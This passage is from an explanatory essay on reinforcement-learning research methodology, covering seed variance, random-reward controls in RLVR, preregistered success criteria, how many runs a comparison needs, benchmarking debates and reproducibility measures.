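Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic problems to avoid memorized questions. They took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training and trained each version in eight separate runs with random rewards.

At the end of general pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised this by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. OLMo's developers then continued training on more selective data, and the first version saved after that change solved 13.5%. Random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points, but almost all of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve versions saved during this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and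 exceeded 10 points for only three.

Memorized answers can't explain gains on newly generated problems. To test the explanation that Chen and colleagues gave, Mao and colleagues had two versions of the model learn from exactly the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each:

| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained | Starting score | Best run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
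| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | 4.5 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers, although the same mistakes were rewarded by chance for both versions. Mao and colleagues conclude that the model's own state matters, not only the quality of the answers. But the comparison on the earlier version's answers depends heavily on one run. That run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which adds 4.2 points to the average over 16 runs, so the other 15 hardly improved. The comparison on the later version's answers is better evidence, because no single run could raise the average by 13.7 points.

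In another test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score rose above 23%. Evidently, the prompt alone can elicit useful behavior that random rewards can then strengthen.

These results show that memorization isn't the whole explanation, but it may still account for much of the gain on MATH-500. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings, so different explanations could be right for different results.

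### Which stage did the researchers repeat?

The random-reward runs varied, which raises the question of how much ordinary RLVR varies between training runs. A paper that reports several seeds may not answer this, because the researchers may have repeated only the test or a different stage of training.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a 7.7-point range that was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. They were repeating supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples, so the result shows that the seed can matter a lot in fine-tuning but is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

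Several other studies from 2026 did repeat the reinforcement learning, usually with three seeds, and mostly found less variation:

- *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new method with DAPO on a 9-billion-parameter model. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, with a 95% interval for the average lead of 1.64 to 4.65.
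- *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports leads over GRPO of between 1.9 and 2.4 points in all six comparisons, three at each of two model sizes.
- *DAGent* (2026) trains research agents and finds standard deviations below 1.6 points, with no single seed reversing the ranking of its two algorithms.
- *QLPO* (2026) finds an accuracy of 69.0% against 68.7% for GRPO, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. Its answers were 27% shorter, though, and this reduction was consistent across seeds.

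These spreads are smaller than those in the random-reward runs because a correct reward pulls every run in the same direction, and averaging over many benchmarks hides changes on any one of them. The estimates are also even less precise than those in the Breakout experiments, because they come from three runs instead of five. DAPO's standard deviation in the 14-benchmark comparison was 0.32, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.17 to 2.0.

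On a single small benchmark, the ranking can easily change. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a method called Cue-GRPO with GRPO on AIME problems:

| Training seed | Pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@256, Cue-GRPO | Pass@256, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 46.7 | 44.4 |

Cue-GRPO led on pass@256 with every seed, but on pass@1 only with seed 42, which the main experiment used. Seed 42 also gave the largest lead on pass@256. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a study of visual Sudoku puzzles, the first seed likewise scored highest of the three, though by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen by luck, but we would also expect it if researchers tend to pursue a method because its first run looked good.

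Counting questions instead of runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) trains with two seeds and finds gains of 1.0 and 0.7 points over GRPO. Pooling 21,342 answers from both seeds gives a p-value of 0.00027, which is good evidence that these particular trained models differ. But a test that treats each pair of runs as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.11. The paper describes its two seeds as only an indication of the variance.

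### Controls for a recipe claim

A claim that a recipe works in general needs evidence from a second model family. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math don't count as two families, because they responded similarly to many of the uninformative rewards. OLMo is a useful choice because its developers publish the training data, so researchers can check whether it contains the test questions. Results can also vary within a family. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo that both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training. After training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

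The check also needs a run with random rewards that keeps the prompt, the clipping, the number of steps and everything else the same. The run must be long enough, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to benefit from random rewards only after about 100 steps. It should be repeated with several seeds, because half of the runs may improve greatly while the others don't improve at all. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random rewards. The difference of 7.7 points is only a rough estimate of what the correct answers contributed, because correct rewards may strengthen some of the same habits as random ones.

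Kirouane and Petrocheilos included a random-reward control when they followed their fine-tuning with RLVR. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with the real reward and stayed about the same with the random one. The improvement therefore came from the information in the reward.

Finally, researchers should repeat the training for both the new recipe and its baseline, starting from the earliest stage that the claim covers. Runs that share one fine-tuned starting model, like those in *MLToolBench*, are enough to compare two ways of doing the last stage. If the recipe includes the fine-tuning, each repeat has to include it too, and the scores may vary much more. With the variation that Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw in fine-tuning, detecting a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40 runs per recipe, more than they had the resources to run.

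## Designing a comparison that can support its claim

Before training anything, a researcher has to decide which claim the experiment should support, because different claims need different experiments. Suppose someone has changed PPO and the new program scores higher on Walker2d. They might want to claim that the new program is better on this task, that the change causes the gain, or that the program works well without tuning.

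### Three claims and their designs

To claim that one program is better than another on a task, the researcher compares the two complete programs, gives both the same tuning budget and trains them on new seeds. The programs can differ in many ways, because the claim doesn't attribute the better result to any particular difference.

To claim that one component causes the gain, a researcher needs to compare programs that differ only in that component. The researcher also has to make this comparison both with and without the other changes, as in the two-by-two comparison of PPO and TRPO.

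To claim that a program works without tuning, a researcher has to fix its settings before running it on the task. They can choose the settings on some tasks and test them on others. Castro recommends this separation and says it has become less common on Atari, where researchers once tuned on five games and tested on the rest. Testing on Walker2d with new seeds isn't enough if the settings were tuned on Walker2d. The separation matters when people can't tune on the real system. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that controls a data center's cooling, where an engineer may not be able to try even a handful of settings.

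Some papers claim that a new algorithm succeeds where an existing one fails. One good configuration is enough to show that the new algorithm can succeed, but showing that the existing one fails is much harder, because an untested configuration might work. Most of the tuning effort should therefore go into the existing algorithm.

### A worked plan for a change to PPO

In this invented example, a researcher has written a version of PPO with adaptive clipping. After each update, the program measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies. If the divergence is too large, it narrows the clipping range for the next update. The researcher also made the starting weights in the policy's last layer smaller. In three runs on Walker2d, the new program beat ordinary PPO by about 600 points, and the researcher believes that adaptive clipping caused the gain by keeping updates small.

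The claim is that adaptive clipping raises PPO's average return on Walker2d-v5 after one million steps, when both programs start with small weights and are tuned equally. Walker2d is a fair choice because PPO's developers published results on it, so the baseline has no obvious disadvantage. Ordinary PPO scores about 3,000, and the researcher decides that a gain under 300 wouldn't justify the extra code.

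**Fixing the criterion.** The experiment succeeds if the 95% interval for the gain lies entirely above zero and the average KL divergence between successive policies falls by at least a fifth. Also requiring a measured gain of at least 300 would be a mistake, because if the true gain were exactly 300, the measured gain would fall short about half the time.

The experiment uses four programs, one for each combination of fixed or adaptive clipping with ordinary or small starting weights. The main comparison is between the two programs with small starting weights. The researcher names it in advance so that nobody can later pick the most favorable of several comparisons.

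**Tuning.** Each program gets 20 random groups of settings and runs each group with five tuning seeds, for a total of 400 runs across all programs. Adaptive clipping has one extra setting, the target KL divergence, which the researcher must tune within the same 20 groups.

**Counting the test runs.** Ten runs of ordinary PPO had a standard deviation of about 500. By the earlier formula, detecting a gain of 300 takes 15.7 × 500²/300², or about 44 runs per program. The researcher plans 50 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The table shows what 50 runs of each program can detect.

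| Question | Standard error | Effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Does adaptive clipping help with small weights? | 100 | 280 |
| Does it help on average over both kinds of weights? | 71 | 198 |
| Does its effect depend on the weights? | 141 | 396 |

The last question needs the most runs because its answer is a difference between two differences, which combines the noise from four averages. Detecting a 300-point difference of this kind would take about 88 runs per program.

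Pairing the runs could reduce the number needed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests giving the environment and the agent separate random number generators, so that two programs can start from the same sequence of positions. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5, the main comparison would need only half as many runs. But sharing seeds produced only a weak correlation in the Atari runs by Agarwal and colleagues, so it would be unwise to rely on this reduction.

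The researcher saves the settings and the criterion with a date, then trains all four programs on 50 new seeds. They repeat a run with the same seed if the computer crashes, but keep the run in the results if the learning itself breaks down.

The whole plan takes 600 runs. At an hour each on one processor core, a 32-core machine would finish in about 19 hours.

Suppose the average returns are:

| | Ordinary starting weights | Small starting weights |
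|---|---|---|
| Fixed clipping | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| Adaptive clipping | 3,050 | 3,600 |

The new program still beats ordinary PPO by 600 points, as it did in the trial runs. But when both programs start with small weights, adaptive clipping adds only 100 points, with a 95% interval of about −100 to 300. Without adaptive clipping, the smaller starting weights add 500 points. The result doesn't meet the experiment's criterion, and the researcher should report that most of the gain came from the starting weights.

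Other results would allow different conclusions:

| Gain from adaptive clipping, with small weights | KL divergence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (300 to 700) | falls by half | The gain is large enough to be useful, and the proposed explanation is plausible. |
| 500 (300 to 700) | unchanged | The gain is useful, but the explanation is wrong. |
| 250 (50 to 450) | falls by half | Adaptive clipping helps, but perhaps too little to be worth using. |
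| 150 (−50 to 350) | falls by half | The gain could be useful or zero, so the question is still open. |
| 0 (−200 to 200) | falls by half | A gain of 300 is very unlikely. |
| −400 (−600 to −200) | falls by half | Adaptive clipping makes PPO worse on this task. |

Even the first of these results wouldn't prove that smaller updates caused the gain, because adaptive clipping might also change something else. The researcher could test this with a fifth program that has fixed clipping and a learning rate low enough to give the same KL divergence. If this program gained just as much, smaller updates would be the likely cause, and lowering the learning rate would be enough to get them without adaptive clipping.

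The conclusions also apply only to the settings the search found. With five tuning seeds, the search may have missed the best settings for one of the programs, and the interval from the 50 test runs does not account for that uncertainty. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* proposes estimating this uncertainty by resampling the tuning runs many times and choosing the best settings again each time.

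None of these results would show that adaptive clipping works without tuning. To test that, the researcher could run the two programs with small weights on five other robots, keeping the settings chosen on Walker2d. With 50 runs of each program on each robot, this would take another 500 runs.

### A criterion that the researchers missed

*RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set a criterion in advance for a real experiment. When a language model plays a game, it usually writes some reasoning and then its move. The game uses only the move, but training changes the probability of every token the model wrote. Since the model could have worded the same move in many ways, the wording adds noise to the update. RLiD avoids this by having the model pick a label from a menu of moves without writing any text.

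RLiD was tested on a version of the Countdown puzzle with a menu that shows the result of each possible step. Each average covers eight training runs, except the third, which covers seven.

| Program | Penalty for favoring certain labels | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Picks from the menu (RLiD) | yes | 44.4% |
| Writes reasoning, then picks from the menu | yes | 44.2% |
| Picks from the menu | no | 33.1% |
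| Writes only an answer | no | 32.0% |
| Writes short reasoning and an answer | no | 30.7% |

RLiD beat the two ordinary text-writing programs by 12 to 14 points, but most of this lead came from the penalty in the second column. Language models tend to prefer some labels, such as A, regardless of what they stand for, and reinforcement learning can make this worse. RLiD without the penalty did about as well as the program that wrote only an answer, and a program that wrote reasoning first did about as well as RLiD when it was also given the penalty. RLiD was still faster, taking 26 seconds per training step compared with 56 for the program that combined reasoning with the menu.

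Chen and colleagues tuned each program's learning rate using separate puzzles and one training seed. They then included that seed in the reported averages, which could favor a program that happened to do well on it. Leaving that seed out reduces RLiD's lead over the answer-only program only slightly, from about 12.4 points to 12.0.

A direct test of the proposed mechanism used FrozenLake, a small game about crossing slippery ice, and a model with so few possible wordings that the probability of each could be calculated. One version of the training credited the whole text, and another credited only the move. In an early set of 40 paired runs, the move-only version had about 7% more area under its learning curve, a statistically clear advantage.

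They then planned a new experiment with eight new seeds and a third version, which averaged the update over four wordings of the same move. They decided beforehand that the mechanism would pass only if all of the following were true:

- The move-only version had at least 10% more area under its curve than the whole-text version.
- The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.
- The move-only version was ahead on at least seven of the eight seeds.
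- Averaging over four wordings recovered at least half of the gain.

The measured advantage was 1.3%, and the move-only version was ahead on five seeds. The averaging version did slightly better than the move-only one, although it removed less of the noise. Chen and colleagues concluded that RLiD's benchmark gains "should not be attributed to" removing this noise.

The 10% requirement was strict, since the experiment would have missed it about half the time even if the true advantage were exactly 10%. But the 95% interval ran from roughly −4% to 7%, so the miss probably wasn't bad luck. A smaller benefit is still possible. The new experiment also used longer reasoning and fewer updates than the early runs, and it left out the invalid answers that most of those runs allowed. If the team had stopped after the early runs, it could have published a significant result in favor of its explanation.

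### Should researchers benchmark less?

Most reinforcement learning papers propose an algorithm and show that it beats others on a benchmark. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) surveyed 144 papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference that contained experiments and found that 131 did this. Only 51 included an experiment designed to show how an algorithm works.

Jordan and colleagues argue that ranking algorithms reliably usually takes too much computation. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small, classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each algorithm on each task, and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew small samples from these results to imitate ordinary experiments. Bootstrap intervals for the algorithms' overall scores were often too narrow, and they advise against relying on such intervals with fewer than 100 runs of each algorithm on each task,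 which means at least 11,200 runs for a benchmark of this size. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs of each algorithm on each task, or 112,000 in total.

Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs per game were enough for sound intervals on Atari. The two results are compatible because the tests were different. Agarwal and colleagues checked the interquartile mean of one algorithm, while Jordan and colleagues used ordinary means and counted a failure if any of the eight intervals missed its true value. The figures from Jordan and colleagues are a strong argument against ranking many similar algorithms with a few runs each, but a weaker one against a narrow comparison like the one with adaptive clipping, which needs 50 runs per program because it compares two programs on one task.

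As an alternative, they recommend what they call scientific testing, and illustrate it with a small four-room maze. Some agents received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, while others started each episode in places they had rarely visited. To test whether these methods improved the agent's behavior everywhere or only along its usual routes, they compared the value of the learned policy with the best possible value in every part of the maze. Changing the starting place improved behavior over a larger area. Surprisingly, none of the methods came close to the best possible values, perhaps because the size of the learning steps never decreased.

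Each method needed only 100 runs in a tiny maze, but the explanation may not hold for a large neural network, which can't simply count its visits to each place. Jordan and colleagues would therefore still use benchmarks to check whether an idea works outside a controlled experiment.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* similarly advises most researchers not to rank algorithms, because no small set of tasks represents every problem people might use them on. But it defends benchmarks as a way to find faults. On Mountain Car, for example, a simple older algorithm finds a good policy in about a dozen episodes, so a new algorithm that takes far longer has a weakness worth investigating. The paper also accepts demonstrations without a baseline when nobody has solved a task before, because one success shows that the task can be solved.

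Castro is more concerned with the gap between theory and software, which affects the agent as well as the task. The theory usually assumes that the agent's observation contains everything it needs to choose well. A single frame of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so Atari programs usually give the agent the last four frames, which only partly solves the problem. Many programs also clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a reward of 1,000 counts the same as a reward of 1. A theorem about the algorithm may therefore not apply to the program.

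Castro would keep the Atari benchmark even though the best agents already exceed human scores. Professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit an algorithm. Reviewers also know the games well. He also suggests looking for patterns in the results for individual games, though with five runs per game, such patterns are better used as ideas for the next experiment than as conclusions.

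Benchmarking can also help explain results. Engstrom and colleagues explained PPO's benchmark lead by running more programs on the same tasks. But their study needed hundreds of trained agents, and researchers have less computing power for such work when their field expects every paper to beat a long list of rivals.

### Shared code and checklists

These experiments take less work with shared reference programs, because a researcher can start from a baseline whose normal scores are already known. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) collects records of complete experiments from many contributors. If a new run of a baseline scores well below the recorded runs, something is probably wrong with the new run.

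The drawback is that a mistake in a popular program can spread, as OpenAI's value clipping did. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) examined papers from five machine learning and computer vision conferences and counted the acknowledgments of earlier code in their programs. The most popular fifth of those sources received 81.5% of the acknowledgments.

Conferences have also tried to improve papers by asking authors to complete checklists and release their code. There is limited evidence that this works, and little of it concerns reinforcement learning. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a checklist, a code policy and a challenge to reproduce its papers. The organizers reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) that there was not yet conclusive evidence that these measures had improved the research.

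Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, found that language processing papers reported more about their settings and results after conferences adopted a checklist. Reviewers also gave papers that promised code an 8% higher score for reproducibility. But the reviewers were only predicting whether results could be reproduced, and careful authors may be more likely to release code.

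Attempts at reproduction are better evidence. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to reimplement 255 papers without their authors' code. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, he succeeded with 63.5% of them, or 85% when the authors helped. The best predictor of success was how clearly the paper explained the method. Released code doesn't replace a clear explanation, because rerunning the same program repeats its mistakes.

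Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, watched 47 people try to run methods from computational social science. Some worked from the original instructions, some from instructions improved with a checklist, and some from improved instructions with the software already installed. The last group succeeded most often and finished fastest. The groups worked with different versions of the code, so the instructions and the installed software may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result supports publishing a ready-to-run environment along with the code.

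Code sharing fell in 2025 at all five conferences that Hicsonmez and colleagues studied. They suggest that authors who can't release their code submit training logs, the model's outputs and the script that scores them. In a small trial, five experienced reviewers took about 5 minutes to check a short scoring script and 45 to 60 minutes to check a longer one. Such checks would catch errors in calculating or copying a score, but they wouldn't catch forged outputs or show whether the authors had tuned their baseline fairly.
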